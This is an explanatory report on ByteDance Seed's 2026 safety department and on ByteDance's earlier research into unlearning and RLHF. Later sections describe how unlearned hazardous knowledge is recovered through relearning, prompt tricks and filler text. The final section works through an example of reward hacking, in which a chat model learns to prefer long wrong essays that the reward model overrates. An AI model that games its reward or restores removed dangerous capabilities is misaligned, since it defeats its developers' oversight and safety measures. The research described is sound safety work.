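# ByteDance Seed's alignment and safety research before its October 2026 safety department

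## The new department and the teams behind the earlier research

ByteDance is a Chinese technology company, founded in 2012, that owns the video apps TikTok and Douyin and the AI assistant Doubao. It set up its AI research lab, Seed, in 2023. Seed builds the models behind Doubao, along with models for images, video, speech and robots. In October 2026, news came out that Seed was setting up a department for alignment and preparedness. Alignment means making a model behave as people intend and within safety limits. Preparedness means testing for and guarding against severe risks from more capable models, such as a model helping someone build a weapon. ByteDance's researchers had been publishing on parts of both problems since at least 2023, under several team names.

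### How a chat model is made

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short pieces of text: a common word, part of a rarer one, a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Training starts with pretraining, in which developers take a very large body of text and adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that each actual next token becomes more probable. In symbols, they minimise the loss

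$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. The result is good at continuing text and not yet much use as an assistant. Given a question, it may produce five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. It has also absorbed whatever the text contained, including instructions for doing harm.

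Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained model to answer prompts. Developers collect example prompts with good answers and train on the answers, usually with the same loss as pretraining. Many laboratories add a stage before SFT called midtraining, which continues pretraining on a smaller and more carefully chosen mixture of text. Reinforcement learning follows SFT, and the best-known form for chat models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The chat model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates human judgement and training hard against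 it exposes its mistakes.

Much of a chat model's safety behaviour comes from these later stages. A refusal is an answer that declines a request, such as one for a bomb recipe. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get the harmful answer anyway, for instance by presenting the request as part of a story. An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools and acting on other systems, such as a browser or a company's files. Besides writing something harmful, as a chat model can, an agent can delete a database or obey an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page.

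### What Seed announced in October 2026

On 13 October, The Paper, a state-backed Chinese newspaper, reported on an internal Seed email about a new department, "Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness". *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险* (杨, 2026) relayed the report on the news site DoNews the same day. 严林 heads the department and reports to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed. The Responsible AI team and some members of the Chat team move into it.

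TechNode's *ByteDance's Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026), a short English report, names the department's head as Yan Lin, with the family name, Yan, first. The name is easy to confuse with that of Yuan Lin, a Seed researcher whose family name is Lin and who presented the paper-search agent PaSa in a talk (Lin, 2025, *The Framework and Mechanism of AI Agents*). Nothing in the coverage of the department suggests that they are the same person.

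Wu joined ByteDance in early 2025 after almost 17 years at Google, where he became a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind and worked on its Gemini models, according to *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？*, a history of the laboratory published in December 2026 by the technology news site 雷峰网 (Leiphone). He also oversees the development of Seed's foundation models, so the reporting line gives the safety department direct access to the person who runs model development. A dispute over whether a model is ready would also presumably go to him, and he has a strong interest in releasing it.

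ByteDance has had more than one group that works on chat, but the email probably refers to Seed's Chat team. In August 2026, according to 雷峰网, Seed divided post-training (everything after pretraining) between a Work team, for office tasks, programming and agents, and a Chat team under the long-serving manager Zhu Wenjia, for conversation in consumer products such as Doubao. A month later, according to 杨's *消息称豆包开始收缩对话团队* (2026), the business outlet LatePost reported that the Chat team was shrinking because demand for its work had fallen, and that some of its members had already moved to other parts of Seed. ByteDance disputed another part of LatePost's story. 字母榜's *“豆包宇宙”大爆发，chat还是焦点吗？* (2026) quotes Doubao's head of public relations, Liu Xing, who said that a change in a separate product team of fewer than 50 people affected 11 of them, three of whom left, and that talk of layoffs was wrong.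 Liu did not directly address the Seed team. The new department may therefore have taken in people whose previous work was in less demand, but they would still bring useful experience of training the models that Doubao's users talk to.

### The department's tasks

Seed followed the email with a public recruitment post on its WeChat account on 14 October. 凤凰网科技's *字节Seed新部门，全球招募10位顶尖研究员攻坚AGI安全* (2026) covered it in Chinese, and AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) in English. Between them, the email and the post give the department nine tasks:

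1. Model behaviour rules: a specification of how models should behave, with safety guidelines.
2. Safety evaluation: a systematic way of testing how safe a model is.
3. Alignment training: better methods at every stage, with pretraining, midtraining, SFT and reinforcement learning each named in the post, and methods that generalise to risks nobody trained for.
4. Automated attack and defence between models, to keep strengthening their safety.
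5. Protective systems around the models.
6. Risk monitoring, including ways to detect unknown risks, block them and trace their causes.
7. Agent safety, including environments for testing agents.
8. Prevention of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks from advanced models.
9. Outside testing: public cooperation with external research institutions and third-party evaluators.

According to the email, as rendered in Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026), the aim is for advanced models to carry out tasks effectively while staying within safety and authorisation limits. Authorisation matters for agents, which need permission to move money or edit files, unlike a chatbot writing a paragraph.

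Seed has said much more about some of these tasks than others. Training is described most specifically, since the post names the stages. It is also the task the department is least able to do alone. Seed's August reorganisation put pretraining data in one department, some of its reinforcement-learning researchers in another, and post-training in the Work and Chat teams, so safety training "at every stage" means changing what several other groups do. The published accounts give a purpose for automated attack and defence but no method. Usually, one model writes attacks, a second tries to withstand them, and developers train on the failures.

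CBRN risk is the least documented of the department's tasks. It appears in accounts of the internal email, but neither 凤凰网科技 nor AsiaOne mentions it in describing the public post, whose closest item is preparation for unknown or emerging risks. A day later, the financial daily Securities Times (证券时报) described the same email in *字节跳动设立大模型安全与对齐部门 聚焦Agent安全与前沿风险* and mentioned only risks from "frontier capabilities". The public commitment on CBRN therefore rests on a newspaper's account of an internal message, though these omissions are not evidence that Seed dropped the task.

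### Staffing and resources

The post invited 10 researchers from anywhere in the world to work in Beijing, Shanghai or San Jose, California. Seed promised the department computing capacity and research resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams. It described the commitment as long-term but gave no figure. If Seed keeps that promise, it matters more than the headcount, because training experiments on large models are expensive and a safety team without computing power can do little beyond testing finished products. Ten hires would add about one per cent to a laboratory that 雷峰网 puts at roughly 1,000 people, and the number who joined the department from the two existing teams is not public.

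Seed's stated reason for the investment is commercial as well as protective. In the post, it called safety and alignment core capabilities that determine whether models can be deployed at scale, which is easy to believe given its recent products. Seed2.1, released in June 2026, handles files, calls tools, writes code and sets up the environment to run it. It is available through Doubao, ByteDance's coding tool TRAE and its cloud service. Doubao had 382 million active users that month, according to data from the firm QuestMobile cited in 郑's *字节Seed单设安全部门*, an analysis for the financial site Wallstreetcn. 郑 also points out that people who will let a model draft an email may not let it into their company's internal systems.

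Regulation also encourages this work. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and other bodies issued guidance that gives users the right to know about an agent's autonomous decisions and to make the final decision themselves. It bars agents from acting beyond their authorisation and calls for attack detection, permission management, supply-chain security, third-party evaluation and limits on agents' behaviour. The department's reported tasks also include third-party evaluation, and its behaviour rules, protective systems and risk monitoring partly overlap with the guidance's other measures. The reported tasks do not name permission management or supply-chain security. 郑 sees the overlap but doubts that regulation alone explains the reorganisation. That seems right, because a laboratory that wants companies to buy agents would need most of this work anyway.

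### Was it the first in China?

Several outlets repeated the claim that Seed is the first frontier AI laboratory in China to set up a standalone safety and alignment department. AsiaOne and Yicai Global attribute it to The Paper, but 证券时报 attributes it to ByteDance itself, so The Paper may well have been passing on the company's own description.

The claim rests on the argument that other Chinese model developers mostly keep such work inside company-wide security and compliance systems. "Mostly" allows for exceptions, and much also depends on which laboratories count as "frontier" and what makes a department "standalone". None of these reports names the laboratories that Seed is said to have preceded, or compares their organisation with Seed's. The company's claim is plausible but unconfirmed. AsiaOne makes the weaker claim, which is easier to accept, that major Chinese developers have rarely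 disclosed any dedicated effort on frontier-model safety.

### What Seed has not disclosed

The most important unknown is how much power the department has over releases. 郑 notes that public material does not show whether it takes part in pre-release model reviews, can demand further tests, or can suspend a feature. ByteDance also hasn't published how work is divided between the former Responsible AI and Chat staff. The value of the reorganisation depends on these details, because even excellent evaluations can have no effect if the results arrive after the launch date is fixed.

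For comparison, 郑 points to the Responsible Scaling Policy of the American developer Anthropic, which sets safeguards that must be in place once a model reaches certain levels of capability. Seed's October announcements, at least as the press reported them, contain no such thresholds and don't specify which models and products the safety evaluations will cover or when an outside tester would see a model. Seed's promise to seek independent testing could mean giving testers access to an unreleased model, with time to act on the findings, or running a benchmark on a product already in use.

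Later material adds little about the department. In November ByteDance Seed was still advertising the 10 positions on its website, under a line about advancing capabilities and safety "in tandem". On 3 December Zhu Wenjia gave a talk that *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026) describes as the first systematic public account of Seed's technical thinking by a member of its management. The 25 points it draws from the talk deal with scale, computing efficiency, organisation and Seed's decision not to train on the outputs of other companies' models. None of them covers the department or safety. Zhu does expect the written reasoning of future models to become less readable, as more of their thinking happens in internal states that never turn into text. He made this remark for another reason, but it bears on the department's work because anyone who plans to monitor models by reading their reasoning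 would have to allow for this change.

### The Responsible AI team and its predecessors

The history of the older of the two groups that moved into the department is only partly documented. ByteDance set up a research division, AI Lab, in 2016, when its main business was recommending news and videos. At the company, "Responsible AI" first referred to the problems of that business. In an undated talk, *Bytedance's Responsible AI*, Li Hang, who directed AI Lab, listed openness, accountability, fairness, privacy and security as the guiding principles. He described work on harmful content, on data protection, and on whether people could understand and control recommendation algorithms and whether the results were varied and fair.

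The team reportedly dates from 2021. A job advert from August of that year, posted by Zhang (2021), in *[Jobs] Research Scientists at ByteDance AI Lab, London, UK*, describes a new group for machine-learning fairness in TikTok's London office. The group was to support all of ByteDance's products "from the perspectives of Responsible AI" and to research explainability, robustness and privacy as well as fairness. The advert is consistent with the 2021 date, but it doesn't show whether this group became the later team or was a separate one that used the same label.

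When ByteDance formed Seed in 2023, AI Lab continued alongside it for a time. According to 雷峰网, ByteDance moved AI Lab's remaining research, including AI for science, robotics and responsible AI, into Seed around early 2025, and Li Hang began reporting to Wu. By then the focus of the research had also changed. A later ByteDance job advert describes a Seed Responsible AI team that studies agents and foundation models, tries to make them "more reliable, safe, and trustworthy", and contributes to the safety and ethics of products.

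The team's web page shows that it interpreted that brief broadly. In June 2026, ByteDance Seed's *Responsible AI* described the team's mission as promoting safe and sustainable AI through research on its "core mechanisms", and displayed three selected papers. One presents PaSa, the paper-search agent. Another is about how language models store and retrieve knowledge, and the third trains agents to decide what to remember. None is about refusals, jailbreaks or weapons. The selection is not a full list of the team's work, but it is a reason not to assume that everything from Responsible AI is safety research, or that all of Seed's safety research came from that team.

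Other groups certainly did some of the earlier research. ByteDance also advertised a role in Seed's Global Data Team that involved research on AI safety and designing safety evaluations for its models. In July 2024, ByteDance described an "Alignment team" on its Doubao research site that worked on instruction tuning (a form of SFT), reward models, RLHF and a variant of RLHF with AI feedback. By December of that year, ByteDance's site credited the same list of work to the "Post-Training team". Alignment in that older sense covered making a model helpful and pleasant to use as much as making it safe, so the 2024 team was not an early version of the 2026 department.

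Because team names changed so often, the affiliation on a paper's title page is the best evidence of who did the work. The 2023 paper on unlearning, which trains a model to stop giving harmful answers, lists ByteDance Research. It is unclear how ByteDance Research related to AI Lab and the Responsible AI team, so crediting the paper to Responsible AI would be a guess. Two defences from 2025 came from Seed. In Answer-Then-Check, a model drafts an answer and reviews it before replying. Any-Depth Alignment catches harmful answers while the model is still writing them. A Seed affiliation does not show which team inside Seed did the work. ByteDance's other security teams also publish papers, which are company research but not Seed's.

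## Unlearning harmful answers from negative examples

RLHF requires many human judgements about which answers are good. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) asked how well a developer could align a model using only bad examples. All three worked at ByteDance Research in San Jose. Their October 2023 paper was among the first to apply unlearning to large language models. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows a particular behaviour or piece of knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Researchers had developed it mainly for classifiers, often so that companies could delete a person's data on request.

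Bad examples cost little to collect because users report them and red teams (people or programs that deliberately provoke bad output) can produce them in bulk. Yao and colleagues also argued that a developer with little money should stop harmful answers before working on helpful ones, because one terrible answer can destroy the trust earned by hundreds of good ones.

### The setting and the four goals

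The method uses two datasets. The forget set contains harmful prompts, each paired with an answer the model should not give. The normal set contains ordinary prompts and answers, and is meant to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour. Neither set has to come from the model's training data. The harmful pairs serve as examples of harmfulness in general, and the developer hopes the model will stop giving harmful answers to other prompts too.

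The paper sets four goals:

1. Effectiveness: on prompts in the forget set, the output should differ substantially from the unwanted answer.
2. Generalisation: the same should happen on similar prompts that the forget set does not contain.
3. Utility: on normal prompts, the output should stay as close as possible to the original model's.
4. Low cost: the procedure should need nothing like the computing time of retraining.

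Older work on classifiers used a stricter standard, under which an unlearned model should behave like one that never saw the deleted data. Checking this for a language model would mean training a second one from scratch, which is far too expensive, so the 2023 paper judges success by output alone. Because it assumes the developer has no examples of good answers to harmful prompts, it counts any harmless output as a success, including blank space and nonsense.

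### Gradient ascent on a harmful token

Ordinary training lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the software computes the gradient, the direction of change in the parameters that raises the loss fastest, and moves the parameters the opposite way. Gradient ascent moves them along the gradient instead:

$$\theta_{t+1} \leftarrow \theta_t + \lambda \nabla_{\theta_t} \ell(h_{\theta_t}(x), y)$$

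Here $x$ is a harmful prompt, $y$ the harmful answer, $h_{\theta_t}(x)$ the model's prediction, $\ell$ the loss and $\lambda$ the step size. Each update makes $y$ less probable.

A toy model has three possible next tokens. Asked how to hurt people, it gives "poison" a probability of 0.6, "fire" 0.3 and "sorry" 0.1. The forget set contains the answer "poison". A language model computes a score for each token, then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The gradient of the loss is therefore $p - 1$ for the score of "poison" and $p$ for the score of any other token, where $p$ is the token's probability. If $\lambda = 1$ and the update changes the scores directly, the first step adds −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 to the three scores. The probabilities become 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12. After three steps they are 0.07, 0.83 and 0.10.

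"Poison" has nearly gone, as intended, but "fire" has taken most of its probability, because the update favours whatever was already likely. Nothing in the formula specifically favours "sorry". A real forget set contains many answers, so training would push "fire" down too, leaving text that nobody listed as bad, which often isn't language at all.

Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point, because a token's loss grows without limit as its probability approaches zero. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) identifies this as the reason the method often ends in exploding gradients and a ruined model. Yao and colleagues knew the method was considered coarse, but expected large models to have enough capacity to tolerate it.

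Their trial runs on OPT-1.3B, a small open model with 1.3 billion parameters, were less reassuring. After about 200 batches of gradient ascent, the loss on harmful samples had passed 60, a very high value, but the model still answered harmful prompts with insults and crude remarks. It stopped only after about 1,000 batches, when it output only whitespace. The loss measures how improbable one particular answer has become, and a model can be offensive in many other ways, so a developer who watched only the loss would have stopped training far too early. But continuing to 1,000 batches also made the model answer ordinary questions with nonsense. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, it repeated the word "Answer" between rows of hash signs.

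### The full objective

To keep the model usable, the paper adds two terms to the forgetting term:

$$\theta_{t+1} \leftarrow \theta_t - \epsilon_1 \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{fgt}} - \epsilon_2 \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{rdn}} - \epsilon_3 \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{nor}}$$

The weights $\epsilon_1$, $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_3$ balance the terms. The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fgt}}$, is the negative of the ordinary loss on the harmful answers, so minimizing it is gradient ascent on that loss. The software computes it only on the answer tokens, which worked much better than including the prompt.

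The second term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rdn}}$, is the ordinary loss on each harmful prompt paired with random harmless answers to unrelated questions, typically taken from the normal set. These answers make no sense as replies, but they are grammatical, so training on them is meant to remove the harmful content while preserving the model's ability to form sentences.

The third term keeps the model close to its original self on normal prompts:

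$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{nor}} = \sum_{(x,y) \in D^{\text{nor}}} \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}\big(h_{\theta^o}(x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, h_{\theta_t}(x, y_{<i})\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the current model $\theta_t$'s next-token probabilities have moved from those of the original model $\theta^o$ at each position $i$ in a normal answer, and is zero when they agree. Keeping it small preserved normal behaviour better than training on the normal answers. The two datasets also had to share a format. If the harmful examples were questions and the normal ones were book text, the model could learn to misbehave on any question, harmful or not.

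The paper also gives a mathematical argument for including random answers. A small step of gradient ascent raises the harmful answer's loss by about $\lambda \|g\|^2$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss on that answer. This rise is tiny when the model is nearly certain of the harmful answer, because $g$ is then small. Including a random answer, whose loss has gradient $r$, changes the rise to about $\lambda \|g\|^2 - \lambda\, g \cdot r$. The extra term helps if $r$ points away from $g$, and the authors hope that some randomly chosen answers will meet this condition. Others could have gradients that point the same way as $g$ and slow the forgetting. The extra term also shrinks as $g$ shrinks, though more slowly. The case for including random answers therefore has to rest on the experiments.

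### Harmful answers, copyrighted text and hallucinations

Yao and colleagues tested three models, OPT-1.3B, OPT-2.7B and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, on three kinds of unwanted output.

For harmful answers, the forget set came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of questions and answers labelled for harm, and the normal set came from TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions. The researchers used a classifier trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to judge the answers to 200 prompts in each test. For copyright, they first trained the models on the first Harry Potter novel, then tried to extract its text by giving the models 200 characters and comparing the next 200 they produced with the book. For hallucination, they used HaluEval, a set of misleading questions with made-up answers, and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was clearly more similar to the made-up answer than to the correct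 one.

The table shows the share of unwanted outputs on prompts outside the forget set. Both unlearning columns include the term that protects normal behaviour.

| Unwanted output | Model | Original | Gradient ascent | Gradient ascent and random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | OPT-1.3B | 53% | 3% | 7% |
| | OPT-2.7B | 52.5% | 4% | 4% |
| | Llama 2 7B | 51.5% | 1% | 3% |
| Copyrighted text | OPT-1.3B | 20% | 0% | 0% |
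| | OPT-2.7B | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| | Llama 2 7B | 81% | 0% | 1% |
| Hallucinations | OPT-1.3B | 60% | 9% | 10.5% |
| | OPT-2.7B | 55% | 9% | 12.5% |
| | Llama 2 7B | 45.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

These reductions are large and carry over to new prompts. For comparison, further training on harmless book text left Llama 2's rate of harmful answers roughly unchanged, at 52.5%. But the paper also reports that in 16 of the 18 unlearned cases, more than 80% of the text the models wrote in response to the unwanted prompts was one repeated character. A model producing such output cannot recite Harry Potter or hallucinate much.

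The hallucination result is the easiest to misread because no model learned any facts. According to the paper, a model only had to learn to tell misleading questions from straightforward ones and to stop answering the misleading ones. A user whose honest question resembled one in HaluEval would get no useful reply.

The models still answered normal prompts fairly well. A reward model scored their answers to TruthfulQA questions, and OPT-1.3B's score went from −3.60 to −3.84 with gradient ascent and to −2.98 with random answers added (higher is better). The authors attribute the apparent improvement to chance. Random answers raised the score in all three models, but they also left OPT-2.7B and Llama 2 further from their original answers than gradient ascent without them. The test was narrow because the normal questions came from the same dataset that the third term had used to protect the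 model. It did not cover programming, long conversations or, most importantly for a safety method, harmless questions that sound dangerous.

### The comparison with RLHF

The paper claims that unlearning achieved "better alignment performance than RLHF" with 2% of the computing time. The comparison used one model, OPT-1.3B, on a single A100 GPU. The researchers ran the whole RLHF procedure, including supervised fine-tuning, with mostly default settings.

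| Method | Harmful, forget-set prompts | Harmful, new prompts | Diversity, new harmful prompts | Reward, normal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47% | 53% | 0.80 | −3.60 |
| SFT only | 34% | 38% | 0.81 | −2.92 |
| Full RLHF | 4% | 7.5% | 0.88 | −3.21 |
| Gradient ascent | 1% | 3% | 0.10 | −3.84 |
| Gradient ascent and random answers | 6% | 7% | 0.82 | −2.98 |
| Gradient ascent and a fixed refusal | 1% | 3% | 0.82 | −3.26 |

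Diversity is the share of distinct tokens in an answer, so a value of 0.10 means heavy repetition. The model with the lowest harmful rates in the main experiment therefore mostly printed whitespace or gibberish. The version with random answers wrote sentences, but it was only slightly better than RLHF on new prompts, with 14 harmful answers out of 200 against 15, and worse on the forget-set prompts, with 12 against 8.

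The last row is better evidence for the method. The researchers replaced the random answers with one fixed sentence, "I can't assist it", which takes almost no effort to write, and the model gave harmful answers to 6 of the 200 new prompts. A short refusal is worse than a good answer for a person who needs help, but it is tolerable in a product, unlike whitespace. The 2023 experiment therefore shows that a procedure that needs few resources can make a small model refuse about as reliably as RLHF can. The claim of "better alignment" is too strong, because RLHF also trains a model to be helpful, and helpfulness counted for little in the comparison. By the time of their NeurIPS 2024 slides, Yao and colleagues had changed the wording to "comparable performance".

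Unlearning saves computing time, but the saving matters mostly to developers who would otherwise skip RLHF. A company building an assistant for hundreds of millions of people needs RLHF or something like it anyway to make the answers useful, so unlearning would be an extra step.

*Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, by an independent group (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024), reported a greater loss of quality from gradient ascent. The group tested OPT-2.7B and two sizes of Llama 2 on the same two datasets and had GPT-4 judge the harm. Gradient ascent was usually the best of the existing methods at reducing harmful answers and the worst at preserving normal ones. The group's own method first trains a copy of the model to be more harmful, then subtracts the resulting change in parameters from the original. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, it reached a similar harmful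 rate to gradient ascent with about one-fiftieth of the perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text is. The group was promoting a rival method and may not have tuned its baselines as carefully as possible, but the ByteDance researchers had seen the same weakness in their own trial runs.

### ByteDance's later work on unlearning

Two papers from 2024 continue the work with ByteDance authors on the title page, both in collaboration with universities.

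*Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the field and was later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The first author was at Michigan State University. The three researchers who wrote the 2023 paper gave ByteDance Research as an affiliation, as did Hang Li (probably the Li Hang who directed AI Lab). The review separates two aims that are both called unlearning. Removing the influence of particular data matters most for copyright, while removing a capability, wherever the model learned it, matters most for safety.

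The review is much more cautious than the 2023 paper. Liu and colleagues note that gradient ascent is sensitive to its settings and can collapse. They describe a successor, negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats the unwanted answers as the losing side of a comparison and is less prone to collapse. They also report that other researchers had recovered supposedly forgotten information through further training and jailbreaks, and in one case by storing the model's parameters at lower precision. They call for tests in which someone tries to recover the information, and suggest training in which one side unlearns and the other tries to undo it.

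The second paper, *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning* (Di, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), is more technical. Two of its authors were from TikTok and one, Yuanshun Yao, was from ByteDance Research. Label smoothing is a training technique that makes a model less confident by moving a little of the target probability from the right answer to the others. The paper applies this in reverse during gradient ascent and reports a 66% gain in unlearning accuracy over gradient ascent alone. It is about deleting training data from a model, and removing harmful chatbot answers is at most one application.

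A third candidate, *LLM Unlearning via Loss Adjustment with Only Forget Data* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024), came from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and the consulting firm Accenture, not ByteDance. It is linked to ByteDance through Yang Liu, who co-authored the 2023 paper and also held a post at Santa Cruz. The method resembles the fixed-refusal variant. According to the summary in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025), it pairs each unwanted answer with a safe template and trains the model to tell them apart, so it needs neither a normal dataset nor a copy of the original model.

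Yao and Liu had left ByteDance before Seed's new department existed. The NeurIPS slides list Yao at Meta and Liu at Santa Cruz, with only Xiaojun Xu still at ByteDance Research.

### Whether unlearned knowledge returns

In 2023 the researchers tested their models' replies to new prompts, but did not attack the models to see whether the old behaviour would come back. Others have since run such attacks many times, mostly on models made to unlearn dangerous knowledge, and what was removed usually comes back.

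The standard attack is relearning, in which the attacker gives the unlearned model a little more training. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), an attack recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every method tested, including gradient ascent. This result applies to information learned in pretraining, and to models that remained good at other tasks. A method can remove more information by damaging the model so badly that it is no longer useful.

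Much of the later evidence uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxies benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stand in for knowledge useful in building weapons. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods by retraining the models on the biology material, excluding the test questions. None of the methods prevented relearning after a thorough search for the right learning rate.

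*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) shows how little training can undo unlearning. After unlearning with NPO, Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, answered 26% of the biology questions correctly, about the rate expected from guessing among four options. Its score rose to 51% after three passes through the relearning data, and it reached 63% with 60 relearning examples. With the paper's own defence, the score was only 36% after the same 60 examples, though still above guessing.

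When a model relearns forgotten knowledge after extra training, the training may have taught it afresh. Training on unrelated material is a cleaner test, but the results conflict. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), describes an experiment on RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal response to dangerous topics. Ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities, which those examples could not have taught. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) examined methods of the same family and found that a few relevant examples fully restored the knowledge, while irrelevant ones did not. The disagreement may partly depend on what counts as unrelated. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes relearning to similar syntax, so a harmless dataset could revive forgotten content because its sentences have the same structure.

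Studies of models' internals support the view that the knowledge mostly survives unlearning. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's internal states before and after unlearning. They were nearly identical through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only near the end, where the model forms its output. In experiments with logical clauses, *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that even unrelated training moved the parameters almost exactly back along the path they had taken during unlearning.

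Some unlearned knowledge can be recovered without retraining the model. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) recovered part of it by changing only the prompt. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested five unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, and found that questions requiring multi-step reasoning often recovered more than direct questions. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025), adding filler text raised accuracy to 57.3% for a model unlearned with one method, but had no comparable effect with the other methods.

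These experiments concern knowledge, whereas the 2023 paper was about behaviour. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) is closer to the 2023 paper because it targets toxic language. It also treats recovery by an attacker as a central problem, and its tests include retraining on just 10 of the forgotten examples.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

How much this matters depends on what an attacker can do with the model. If a company keeps the model on its own servers and users can only send it prompts, unlearning can be a useful obstacle alongside refusals and filters, though clever prompts get around some versions of it. If the company publishes the model's parameters or sells a service for customizing them, anyone with a few dozen suitable examples may be able to restore the knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026),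 which proposes a sturdier method for published models, warns developers not to treat unlearning as a complete guarantee of safety.

The 2023 method is a particularly weak candidate for removing weapons knowledge. It was never tested on such knowledge, its success was measured by whether the output was harmless, and the gradient ascent it uses is among the methods that later attacks reversed. A developer that wants the knowledge gone has stronger reason to keep it out of the pretraining data, since unlearning only tries to approximate retraining without that data. Leaving the data out requires deciding in advance what to exclude, and retraining later is expensive.

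*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model so that knowledge of a given topic collects in a separate component, or "sink", and the developer can decide later whether to switch it off. With the Harry Potter sink off, the model matched one retrained without the books and still wrote coherent text. Weapons knowledge would be harder to separate than Harry Potter, which has a clear boundary. The biology that could help someone make a pathogen overlaps with the biology that a vaccine researcher needs, and a developer would have to draw the line between them before training began.

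## Training on human preferences and preventing reward hacking

Unlike unlearning, RLHF relies on a reward model, and the chat model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. This is called reward hacking, because the chat model scores well without doing what developers wanted to reward. In 2024 and 2025, ByteDance's researchers published several ways to limit it. Some were meant to make models safer, but the most detailed work aimed at making them more capable.

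### From comparisons to a score

A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a number, $r(x,y)$. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a layer that outputs a single score. Each training example contains two answers to one prompt, of which a person preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$. Training minimises the pairwise loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

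where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between the scores into a probability that a person would prefer $y_w$. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the predicted probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so a score of 3 on one prompt isn't necessarily equivalent to a score of 3 on another.

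Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chat model to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the chat model during training and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the same model before reinforcement learning. The second term penalises drift from $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, with strength $\beta$. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two models. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes many small updates and limits how far each one can move the model.

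The reward model is trained on a fixed set of answers that people have compared. During reinforcement learning, it scores new answers from a model that keeps changing, and nobody checks most of them. The updates favour answers that score well, including those the reward model overrates.

### A short example of reward hacking

Suppose people often preferred the longer answer in a pair because it was also the more careful one, and the reward model learned to give 2 points for a correct answer and 0.01 for each word. If the chat model is asked for the capital of Australia, a six-word answer naming Canberra scores 2.06, while a 300-word essay naming Sydney scores 3.00.

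Before reinforcement learning, the chat model gives the correct answer 95% of the time. The best model under the objective above gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. The wrong essay's share rises from 5% to 12% with $\beta = 1$, and to 85% with $\beta = 0.2$. With $\beta = 0.2$, the average reward also rises from 2.11 to 2.86, so anyone watching only the reward would think that training had gone well. A larger $\beta$ limits the damage, but it also limits what the model can learn where the scores are right.

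An answer's length can distort the score a reward model gives it. *AutoRule* (2025) cites an experiment in which rewarding only length gave results comparable to those from a learned reward model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a more general fault, in which features that don't affect an answer's true quality, such as length and style, influence its score.

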